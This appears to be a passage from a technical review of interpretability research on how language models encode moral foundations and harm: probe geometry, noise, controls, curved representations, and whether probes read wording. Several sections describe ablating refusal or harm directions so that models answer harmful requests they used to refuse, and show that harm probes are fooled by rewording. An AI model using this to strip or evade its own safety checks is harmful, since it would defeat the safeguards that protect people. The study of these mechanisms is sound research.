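$$\frac{1+5c}{6} = \frac{1+5(0.26)}{6} \approx 0.38$$

of their total squared length. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.379. The figure is higher than 26% because with only six directions, the first component also picks up a sixth of the own parts (0.26 + 0.74/6 = 0.38). For six random directions the formula gives 0.167, and the measured value was 0.179. The match confirms that treating the cosines as equal is reasonable, but as Reblitz-Richardson points out, it is the average cosine in another form and adds no evidence.

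Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions have five "effective dimensions" at every layer, meaning that it takes five principal components to cover 90% of their variance. This figure is not very informative, because the calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions, which leaves at most five dimensions, and six random directions also reach that maximum.

Reblitz-Richardson accepts this but still takes the figure to rule out a collapse. The low cosines do rule one out, but the figure doesn't, because subtracting the average also removes the shared part. If the own parts are equally long and at right angles, the remaining variance is spread evenly over five components at 20% each. Four components then cover only 80%, so the number of effective dimensions is five for any value of $c$ below 1. Even six directions with cosines of 0.96, which would count as collapsed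 under the scheme above, would have five effective dimensions.

### What the controls rule out

All six probes learn to separate loaded text from bland text, and this alone might make their average cosine positive. Reblitz-Richardson tested this possibility with two sets of non-moral directions in OLMo-2 1B.

| Six concepts | Comparison text | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | A matched neutral sentence for each | 0.013 |
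| Moral foundations | A matched neutral sentence for each | 0.26 |
| Non-moral | One set of 40 neutral sentences for all six | 0.53 |

The first control trains probes for sentiment, register (such as formal or casual style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic, using the same procedure and number of training pairs as for the moral foundations. All six probes reached 100% accuracy, so their low cosine isn't due to a failure to learn. That low cosine rules out the possibility that any six probes trained on 32 matched pairs will overlap. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs, the average cosine was 0.22 higher for the moral probes than for the non-moral ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.24.

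The second control shows how easily an overlap can arise with no moral content at all. Suppose that we measure all averages from the centre of the activation space, and that the six concept averages $\mu_i$ and the neutral average $\nu$ all have length $L$ and are at right angles. Subtracting the same $\nu$ from every $\mu_i$ gives

$$\cos(\mu_i-\nu,\;\mu_j-\nu) = \frac{\nu\cdot\nu}{\lVert\mu_i-\nu\rVert\,\lVert\mu_j-\nu\rVert} = \frac{L^2}{2L^2} = 0.5$$

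which is close to the measured 0.53. A study that compares several kinds of harmful text with one pool of harmless text should therefore expect cosines of about this size, even if the kinds of harm have nothing in common inside the model.

Each foundation has its own neutral sentences, so the moral probes avoid most of this problem, though they may not avoid all of it. The neutral sentences for care and for loyalty are both short statements about people doing unremarkable things, so their averages could be close together. The neutral sentences for tense, grammaticality and topic probably differ more. If so, some of the gap between 0.26 and 0.013 comes from the neutral sentences.

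A bigger problem with the controls is that the six non-moral concepts are unrelated, whereas the six moral foundations are related. A fairer comparison would use six related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of illness or six kinds of sport. Related concepts normally share a part. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) examines pairs such as "mammal" and "dog" and finds an average cosine of 0.72 between the narrower concept and the broader one. The part that distinguishes the narrower concept is at right angles to the broader one, just as $e_i$ is to $m$. The corresponding figure for the moral foundations is 0.51, so they seem fairly loosely related, though the two studies estimate their vectors differently.

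Unrelated concepts don't always have a cosine near zero, either. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), which covers 1,036 concepts, the direction from coldness to warmth in the model Qwen3-8B has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other concepts. Its cosine with care versus harm is 0.85, so a moral direction can be close to an emotional one. Reblitz-Richardson did not use emotional concepts as a control and therefore cannot say whether the shared part is moral or emotional.

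### How noisy the directions are

Thirty-two pairs is a small sample for finding a direction in 2,048 dimensions. When Reblitz-Richardson redrew the pairs and retrained the probes, the new directions in layers 6 to 15 had an average cosine of about 0.82 with the originals, just above the threshold of 0.8. Most earlier layers fell below it. In OLMo-2 7B, only 110 of the 192 combinations of foundation and layer met the threshold.

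The check is more lenient than it looks, because a redrawn sample reuses the same sentences. The effect is easiest to calculate for a difference-in-means vector. Let $D$ be the squared length of the true difference and $E$ the squared length of the noise from having a small sample. The original estimate has squared length $D+E$. Redrawing adds about as much noise again, so the cosine between the redrawn estimate and the original is roughly

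$$\sqrt{\frac{D+E}{D+2E}}$$

This cosine is still 0.71 when there is no true difference. A cosine of 0.82 corresponds to $D = E$, so half of the squared length is noise. Two estimates from separate sets of 32 pairs would then have a cosine of only $D/(D+E)$, or 0.5. These numbers are only a guide, because trained probes behave somewhat differently from differences in means.

Other work also suggests that 32 pairs are too few. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors from small samples with vectors from 500 pairs, across 36 datasets of model behaviours. Most datasets needed about 100 pairs for the cosine between the two vectors to exceed 0.9. A stricter test is to split the material into two halves that share nothing and compare the directions computed from each. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*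 (2026) does this for sentiment, keeping all messages on one topic in the same half.

Noise of this kind doesn't undermine the claim that the directions share a part, but it makes the size of that part much less certain than its existence. Each foundation has different sentences, so the errors should be largely independent, which pulls cosines towards zero. If half of each direction's squared length is noise, an observed cosine of 0.26 corresponds to an underlying cosine of about 0.52, and the shared part would be about half of each direction instead of a quarter.

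The size of the overlap also depends on the method used to compute the directions. At layer 0, differences in means gave an average cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes. For a given foundation, the two methods' directions had cosines of only 0.67 to 0.72 with each other. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that the difference in means keeps more of what all moral text shares, while the probe mainly captures what separates that foundation's sentences from their neutral partners. Probe weights also adapt to the noise in the data, so they may reflect noise as well as signal. For the same reason, *Decoding Semantics from Dynamic Brain Activation Patterns*, a brain-imaging study, converts classifier weights back into activity patterns before interpreting them. A third method, taking the first principal component of the differences within pairs, mostly failed, as the component explained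 only 8 to 11% of the variance and classified sentences poorly.

There is also some doubt about whether plain cosines between probes measure the right thing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asks how well a truth probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. Plain cosines between the probes explained 56% of the variation in performance. A weighted cosine explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top\,\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\,\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\,\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

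Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations on the test texts, so the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts. Dimensions in which the activations hardly vary have little effect on it. Two foundation probes with a plain cosine of 0.26 might rank real texts almost identically or quite differently. Reblitz-Richardson reports only plain cosines, so we can't tell how separate the foundations are in practice.

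### A second set of moral texts

Reblitz-Richardson used the Moral Foundations Vignettes to check that the result isn't limited to sentences generated by Claude. These are short scenarios that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015 with ratings from human respondents. The test used OLMo-2 7B and, for each foundation, the five vignettes that respondents most often assigned to it as intended. The six new directions had average cosines between 0.42 and 0.62, depending on the layer.

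Reblitz-Richardson counts this as a replication of the shared part. But these directions come from subtracting the same neutral baseline from every foundation, and in the earlier control, six non-moral concepts with a shared baseline gave a cosine of 0.53. So vignettes about six unrelated subjects might have produced similar numbers.

Comparing the two data sets with each other is more useful. For the same foundation, the cosine between the direction from the generated sentences and the direction from the vignettes was 0.07 for authority, 0.14 for fairness, 0.17 for loyalty, 0.19 for care, 0.20 for sanctity and 0.21 for liberty. Chance values in this model's 4,096 dimensions are around 0.016 in magnitude, so the two directions have something in common. But these cosines are low for two measurements of what is supposed to be the same thing, and lower than most of the cosines between different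 foundations within the generated data.

Five vignettes give a very noisy direction, which would explain part of this. The shared part may also be all that carries over. The comparison covers matching foundations (care with care, loyalty with loyalty), but a shared part would also make the cosines between different foundations positive. Showing that the model has a direction specific to care would require a clearly higher cosine for care with care than for care with loyalty.

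Interventions could provide separate evidence that the foundations' own parts matter. In OLMo-2 7B, ablating one foundation's direction affected continuations about that foundation more than continuations about the others, and the difference grew from layer 4 to layer 14. Adding the direction also had a selective effect, which increased with steering strength. Reblitz-Richardson calls these checks preliminary because they lack a comparison with random directions, and the largest steering effects came at strengths that take the activations well outside their normal range.

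### Whether the foundations form groups

If the layout followed Moral Foundations Theory, the directions for the individual concerns (care, fairness and liberty) would be closer to one another than to those for the group concerns (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Reblitz-Richardson tested this by comparing the average cosine within the two sets with the average cosine between them. In OLMo-2 1B, the two averages never differed by more than 0.014.

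The accompanying significance test could not have produced a significant result, because six foundations can split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the predicted split had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10. The predicted split never ranked higher than fourth in this model, and the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. These results don't support the predicted grouping, but they don't rule out a weak one.

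Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar directions, did not recover the predicted groups at any layer. At layer 7, loyalty and authority merged first and liberty joined them, although liberty belongs with the individual concerns. Care and sanctity fell in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson calls this the most consistent pattern and suggests that both involve protecting something vulnerable. But care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair at all three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson gives the full set of cosines, so the cosines give little support for this. The two may end up together because neither is close to the cluster of liberty, loyalty and authority.

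In another test, Reblitz-Richardson clustered the moral sentences' activations without using the labels. The agreement between these clusters and the foundations was 0.032 at best, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained with the labels can find the foundations, but the activations for moral sentences differ mainly in other ways.

The foundations also don't differ reliably in how much noise their probes can withstand. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations until each probe failed, and the confidence intervals for all six foundations overlapped. OLMo-2 1B's probes withstood about 2.3 times as much noise as OLMoE's, but this is mostly because OLMoE's activations are smaller. After rescaling, the ratio was about 1.2.

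Reblitz-Richardson defines integration as including a pattern of overlaps that reflects moral psychology. These tests found no such pattern. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the foundations have separate directions that share a part.

### Dilemmas between two foundations

If each foundation has its own direction, a conflict between two of them might appear as a combination of the two. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude generate 20 short dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Each dilemma has a matched neutral sentence. A probe for each of the 15 types gives a direction $d$ of length one, and the score is the share of its squared length that lies in the plane of the two foundations involved:

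$$S = \lVert P_{AB}\,d \rVert^2$$

where $P_{AB}$ is projection onto that plane. A score of 1 would mean that the dilemma direction is entirely a mixture of the two foundations.

In OLMo-2 1B, the average score was 0.118, taking the best layer for each type of dilemma. A random direction would score 0.001, but the shared part alone would give any moral direction a higher score than that, so Reblitz-Richardson also projected each dilemma onto planes of foundations that it doesn't involve, which gave 0.044. The correct pair explains about 2.7 times as much as a wrong pair. Picking the best layer inflates the scores, and averaging over all layers gives 0.091 and 0.039. The ratios are nearly the same in OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE. A dilemma direction has a cosine of roughly 0.27 with each of its own foundations and 0.17 with the others.

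Dilemmas that share a foundation also have more similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.273 at layer 13, compared with 0.196 for dilemmas that share none. This is hard to explain if the model has only one moral direction, because then it shouldn't matter which foundations a dilemma involves. It is some of the best evidence in the study that each foundation's direction has a part of its own, although a dilemma about care and a sentence about care may just use some of the same words.

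About 88% of each dilemma direction lies outside the plane of its two foundations, and adding the other four foundations barely changes this. Reblitz-Richardson interprets much of the remainder as representing the conflict itself, with both claims present but unresolved. Style and noise are more ordinary explanations. The dilemmas are small stories, while the foundation sentences are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes some of the difference between the two sets of directions to this change of style. Each dilemma probe was also trained on only 16 pairs, so much of its direction must be noise. Isolating the conflict would require stories in the same style where the two foundations agree, such as one about an act that is both cruel and disloyal.

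Reblitz-Richardson also argues for tension on the grounds that the two foundations contribute about equally, with the first one's share averaging 0.486. But the calculation assigns their overlap to whichever foundation comes first, so equal contributions should give the first a share somewhat above 0.5. A story that mentions both suffering and broken rules would also activate both directions whether or not the model ranks one above the other.

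### When the layout forms

The Allen Institute publishes copies of OLMo-2 1B saved during training, so Reblitz-Richardson could follow the six directions from the start. The saved copies cover the first 36,000 steps, about 76 billion tokens, or roughly 3% of the model's training text.

| Training step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
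| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

Most of the overlap appears within the first 2,000 steps. It peaks at around step 5,000 and then shrinks slowly, so the foundations become a little more distinct. The exact values need some caution because, in an earlier run without a fixed random seed, the average cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38 from one saved copy to another. Reblitz-Richardson traced these jumps to the random numbers used in the procedure. The later decline from 0.34 to 0.29 is smaller than those jumps.

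Maruyama and Pace found a similar timetable for harm in a related model. In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, they followed seven kinds of harmful request, including violence, financial crime, hate speech and privacy violation, through 39 saved copies of OLMo 3 7B. They used far more data, with 1,000 examples of each kind, and subtracted the average activation on ordinary harmless requests. Each kind of harm settled into a stable relationship with a general harm direction within the first few thousand steps. The seven directions overlapped throughout training without merging. Violence, drug offences, financial crime and non-violent crime stayed close together, and privacy violation stayed furthest from the rest.

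Some of this arrangement was present at step 0, before training. An untrained network still gives each token its own random vector, so two sets of texts with similar vocabulary will have similar average activations. Maruyama and Pace suggest that shared wording or sentence structure is responsible. Their harmless requests also all come from one collection, which adds to the overlap in the way the shared-baseline control showed.

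Reblitz-Richardson's matched pairs are better evidence on this point, because at step 0 their average cosine is only 0.06 and the probes perform at chance, so nearly all of the overlap comes from training. But what the model learned in those first few thousand steps could still be fairly shallow. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) fits a simple model to counts of which words appear near each other. This model reproduces the arrangement found for broader and narrower concepts, with a shared part and a concept-specific part at right angles to it. "Betrayed", "cheated" and "humiliated" appear near similar words, and that alone might be enough to give their directions a shared part.

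## The case for subspaces and curved shapes

Both accounts so far treat each moral concept as a single line, so a text can only have more or less of it. This may be too simple. A punch and a fraud are both harmful, but in different ways, and a model may also need to represent how severe the harm was and whether anyone intended it. Researchers have proposed three richer shapes: subspaces, cones and manifolds.

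### Subspaces, cones and manifolds

Suppose physical harm moves a model's activations along (1, 0) and financial harm moves them along (0, 1). A punch might be at (2, 0), a fraud at (0, 2) and a violent robbery at (2, 2). Describing these acts takes a two-dimensional subspace, a plane, because any single direction loses information. For example, projecting onto the diagonal between the two axes gives the punch and the fraud the same score of 1.41.

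A cone is the part of a subspace that one can reach by adding positive amounts of a few directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define one for refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. Adding more of any direction in the cone must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its replies to harmless ones. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) form such a cone, then (0.6, 0.8) also produces refusals, but (1, −1) may not, because it subtracts some of the second direction.

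Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions. Since they searched for vectors that change the output, this doesn't mean that ordinary requests vary in five ways. They also found that two directions at right angles can still affect each other under intervention, because later layers combine their effects. This is another reason not to treat a cosine of zero between two moral directions as evidence that the model uses them separately.

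A manifold is a curve or curved surface on which distance along the curve has meaning. Suppose five acts of increasing severity lie at equal steps around a semicircle, from (−1, 0) over (0, 1) to (1, 0). Their horizontal coordinates are −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1, so a linear probe could rank the acts perfectly, although it would shrink the gaps at both ends. The curve would matter for steering, because the straight path from the mildest act to the most severe one passes through (0, 0), which is one radius away from all five acts and may be unlike any activation that real text produces.

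### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for a subspace of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe had ten harmful prompts, and ten ordinary instructions served as the safe examples. They then asked how many dimensions the 55 directions fill. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of probe directions (how far the directions extend along each of its main axes), the count is the smallest $K$ for which

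$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; 0.95\,\big(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2\big)$$

The result was one dimension in every layer except the second-to-last. If the directions have equal length and every pair has the same cosine $c$, the first axis holds $(1+54c)/55$ of the total, so $c$ must be about 0.95. By comparison, the six moral foundations in OLMo-2 had an average cosine of about 0.26.

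The shared safe prompts probably explain part of this difference, but six unrelated concepts with a shared baseline reached only 0.53. The harmful prompts also all came from one collection, so the probes may have learned to tell that collection from ordinary instructions. Two other results fit this explanation. Shah and colleagues' clusters of probe directions didn't match the broader categories of harm at all, and the probes' average accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out examples to 0.65 on harmful and safe prompts from other datasets.

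Shah and colleagues ablated both the whole subspace and its dominant direction alone, but steered only along the dominant direction, so only the ablation results allow a fair comparison. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model gave 89 safe replies without any intervention and 91 with either ablation. At the strongest settings, steering away from the dominant direction eliminated unsafe replies, with a small loss of general accuracy. Steering also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%, but in a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the same attack succeeded every time with or without it. Despite the paper's title, these results favour a single harm direction, since ablating the other dimensions as well made no measurable difference.

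Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, which were still about 87% accurate. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found nearly the opposite in a similar test, which is evidence for a single direction rather than a subspace. Before removal, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one about 98% of the time. After removal and refitting, this fell to 60% on average across four models, and to 52% and 54% in two of them, where chance is 50%.

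Neither test can measure how many dimensions harm fills. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference-in-means vector, which makes the harmful and harmless averages identical in the training data. No weighted sum can then have a higher average for the harmful texts, so a new probe has almost nothing to find, even if harm fills many dimensions. The other test removed a probe's direction, which usually leaves some difference between the averages. In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing the probe's direction (1, 0) leaves the harmful texts with an average of 1 on the second coordinate and the harmless ones with an average of 2.

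The harm direction depends on which tokens it is taken from, which is a better reason to doubt that there is only one. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction from the prompt's own tokens with one from the last token before the reply, at the same layer. The two were 73 degrees apart, although each still detected harm well in the kind of activation the other came from. Researchers usually use the last-token direction for refusal, so it may represent more than harm.

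### Why counts of moral dimensions disagree

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much the measured rank of a moral subspace depends on method. The paper takes one difference-in-means vector in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from each of three datasets: short stories about everyday choices, fables, and the commonsense part of ETHICS. Together they give a moral subspace of rank 3. But any three vectors have rank 3 unless one is an exact linear combination of the others, so a fourth dataset would almost certainly have raised the rank to 4.

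Reblitz-Richardson also pooled the differences between individual moral and neutral texts and found that 385 dimensions, about a tenth of the 4,096 available, were needed to capture 90% of their variance. This subspace does not separate moral directions from others, since directions of length 1 for refusal, for the speaker's persona, and even ones chosen at random had projections of 0.7 to 0.8 onto it. A direction drawn uniformly from the whole space would have a projection of about $\sqrt{385/4096} \approx 0.31$, so the random directions presumably resembled the model's activations.

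The count is so large because each pair of texts also differs in subject, wording and length. Suppose one direction holds 7.5% of the variance and 400 others share the rest equally. Reaching 90% then takes 358 directions, nearly all of which have nothing to do with morality. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human harm ratings, reports a similar count for Qwen3-4B's activations on the benchmark's prompts.

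| What the researchers counted | Rule | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 55 harm probes | 95% of squared length | 1 |
| One average difference from each of three moral datasets | Rank | 3 |
| Six moral foundation probes, after subtracting their average | 90% of variance | 5 |
| Activations of prompts rated for harm | 95% of variance | 119 |
| Pooled differences between moral and neutral texts | 90% of variance | 385 |

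Averaging removes most of what is particular to each text, so dimension counts based on averages or probes are low and those based on individual texts are high. The 88% of each dilemma direction that Reblitz-Richardson could not trace to the dilemma's two foundations could likewise include style and noise, which also take up dimensions.

Counting the dimensions that affect a judgement is more informative. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests with opposite moral verdicts and copied only the part of the activations inside the top few directions of a moral subspace from one request to the other. Copying one direction transferred 5% of the full effect on an internal measure of moral judgement. Three directions transferred 46%, eight 59% and sixteen 66%. The direction with the most variance therefore had almost no effect, which is another reason to distrust variance thresholds.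 This is fairly good evidence that moral judgement uses more than one direction, though it comes from one model and measures a projection, not the model's stated verdict.

### Curves in other concepts

The evidence for curves comes mostly from concepts outside morality. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circles for weekdays and months by giving models sums such as "Two days from Monday is" and plotting the two dimensions where their activations varied most. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theory in which distances along such a curve can match distances between the values it represents, if the cosine similarity between nearby points falls as their values move apart.

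*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers averaged the activations for each answer to questions about days, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances on the two curves.

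| Concept | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Letters and ages are the closest analogues to moral severity because they run from one end to another without returning to the start. Their near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two curves that pass through the same points in the same order, at fairly even steps, will have closely correlated distances. The steering results are more convincing because moving along the curve shifted the model's answer through neighbouring values in order, while moving in a straight line made it jump between values that aren't neighbours.

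Even the circle of weekdays may not be a continuous curve. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered the same model around the circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28. Its behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days, as though there were seven separate states. They also looked for text that would produce activations in the gaps. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Uncertainty between two days moved it towards the centre rather than towards the other day. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's guess about the hour by less than 0.02 hours.

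Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so a continuous one might behave differently. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds curved surfaces for continuous quantities, such as the mean and spread a model infers from a series of numbers, but only in numerical tasks.

### Emotion, values and severity

Of the concepts whose shape has been well studied, emotions are the closest to moral concepts. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that emotions form a V, with neutral feeling at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions on the two arms. The curvature was modest, and a linear description still worked well. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that emotions form a circle in a plane. The plane was chosen to match the model's own ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is,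 so the circle may partly come from the ratings.

Values offer a more direct test, because the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 20 values in a base model, Qwen3.5-9B, subtracted their average, and compared the cosines of all 190 pairs with those the circle predicts. In the base model, the rank correlation was 0.46 for directions from averaged contrasts and 0.51 for a version based on sparse autoencoder features. In the instruction-tuned model, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.33. Vectors optimised to change the model's replies showed almost no match with the circle in either model.

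So the directions have some circular order, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The reported p-value, below $10^{-13}$, overstates the evidence, because the 190 cosines between pairs of the 20 directions aren't independent. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also found clusters consistent with Schwartz's circle, in a plane that held 72.5% of the variance among ten value directions. In both studies, however, each value still has its own direction, so the circle describes how the values are arranged and doesn't show that any single value is curved.

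In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for curvature within single traits, including power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They trained small networks to compress activations into a few numbers and rebuild them. They divided the length of the shortest path through the rebuilt activations by the straight-line distance between the compressed versions. Many ratios were far from 1, which they interpret as evidence against a flat space. But the ratio also depends on scale, so a flat network that tripled every distance would have a ratio of 3. Their steering results are better evidence. In two small models, a curved steering method generally beat a linear one, although the curved method also has more settings to tune.

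The closest study of graded moral wrongness is Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They took 16,135 everyday actions that people had judged for moral content, and averaged the activations of the clearest cases in each category to get a prototype. If a model represents degree, clearer cases should lie closer to the prototype. Across 23 models and ten categories, the correlation between clarity and closeness at the best layer averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. It was about 0.10 higher for vices than for virtues. Linear probes for all ten categories together explained at most 26% of the variance.

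A curve could cause such weak results, but so could noisy labels. Each label came from one person, and the score combined how bad the act was with how widely that person thought others would agree. The prototypes are stronger evidence. If virtue and vice were two ends of one line through the average, their cosine would be −1. Li and colleagues found an average of −0.75 for sanctity and degradation but +0.65 for authority and subversion. Two prototypes of equal length with a cosine of 0.65 share about 82% of their squared length, so they look more like the arms of a V. A V spans a plane, though the shared part may be little more than common vocabulary about parents, bosses and rules.

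### How to tell a curve from a line

No published study seems to have directly tested whether moral severity follows a curve or a line. Such a test would need scales of acts, each with at least five levels of severity and as little change in wording between levels as possible. Reblitz-Richardson's paper on refusal contains such a scale, which runs from planning a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. The test would need several scales on different subjects, because neighbouring levels may share vocabulary that distant levels lack, and this alone can produce a curve.

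Researchers could then compare the distances between levels. On a line, the distance from mild to severe equals the distance from mild to moderate plus the distance from moderate to severe. On the semicircle above, the direct distance is 2 and the two shorter ones add up to 2.83. Noise can imitate this. If three levels lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, and noise adds 0.5 to the squared length of each average, the direct distance becomes 2.24 and the sum again becomes 2.83. The remedy is to split the texts into two halves, compute averages $a$ from one and $a'$ from the other, and estimate each squared distance as

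$$\hat d_{ij}^{\,2} = (a_i - a_j)\cdot(a'_i - a'_j)$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel out on average. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) gives a way to compare whole shapes, including lines, logarithmic lines, semicircles and clusters. It reports that different shapes often get close scores, so a good fit to a semicircle would not be enough to show that the shape is a semicircle.

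Steering would be the stronger test. Researchers could move a mild act's activation to the severe end, once along the fitted curve and once in a straight line, while the model rates the act or proposes a punishment. If severity is curved, the curved path should produce the intermediate ratings in order, while the straight path should skip some of them or produce incoherent replies. If severity is linear, the two paths will nearly coincide. The test should include early layers, because Gupta and colleagues found steps there that were much less visible near the output. It should also include new acts of intermediate severity, whose activations should fall between the existing levels if the scale is continuous.

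## The case that probes mostly read wording

Arguments about lines, subspaces and curves all assume that the measurements pick up moral content, which sceptics doubt. Texts about cruelty use different words from texts about kindness, and they often come from different collections with different formats. A probe can use any of these differences, so a "harm direction" may be mostly a direction for violent vocabulary, or for questions that begin with "How do I".

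### How a probe can succeed without the concept

To fit its training examples exactly, a linear probe needs weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w\cdot h_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a moral text and −1 for a neutral one. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's foundation probes has only 64 such equations for its 2,049 unknowns, so one could shuffle "moral" and "neutral" at random and almost always find weights that fit perfectly. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence about the model.

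A probe that is accurate on new examples hasn't purely memorised its training data, but it may still rely on cues that the training and test sets share. If "betrayed" appears in both sets, or if all the harmful texts come from one source, the probe can use the same cue on both.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

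| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have got nearly all of its score by memorising words. The linear probe is much more selective, though its 71% accuracy on meaningless labels is still high.

Control tasks have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, which makes the control unlike natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the labels, which penalises a probe that has to memorise many separate cases. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021)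 notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. This is a problem for moral probes because sentences rarely repeat. If each sentence gets its own random label, any probe will score near chance on new sentences.

A better control for sentences assigns the random labels according to a suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives every activation at a given position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, so a probe can only succeed by detecting the position. For moral sentences, researchers could give each verb or sentence template its own random label.

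### Harm and truth probes on unfamiliar text

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the activations of seven models to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. These classifiers were about 99% accurate on new requests from the collections used in training. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, usually exceeded 95% on those collections. The activation classifiers were between 0 and 31% accurate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that was not in the training data.

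Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly. This is strong evidence that the probes had learned the form of the requests.

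A shifted threshold may account for part of the collapse on HarmBench. All HarmBench requests are harmful, so an accuracy of 0% means they all scored below the threshold, but they could still have scored higher than most harmless requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) confirms that a threshold set on one data set doesn't transfer to another. Its harm probes clearly outperformed keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but they lost much of this advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29 to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports problems when the format changes to long texts or multi-turn conversations.

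When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, including on HarmBench. The models could recognise harm, but the probes had failed to find whatever the models were using to do so. So even if a probe reads wording, the model may still have a representation of harm.

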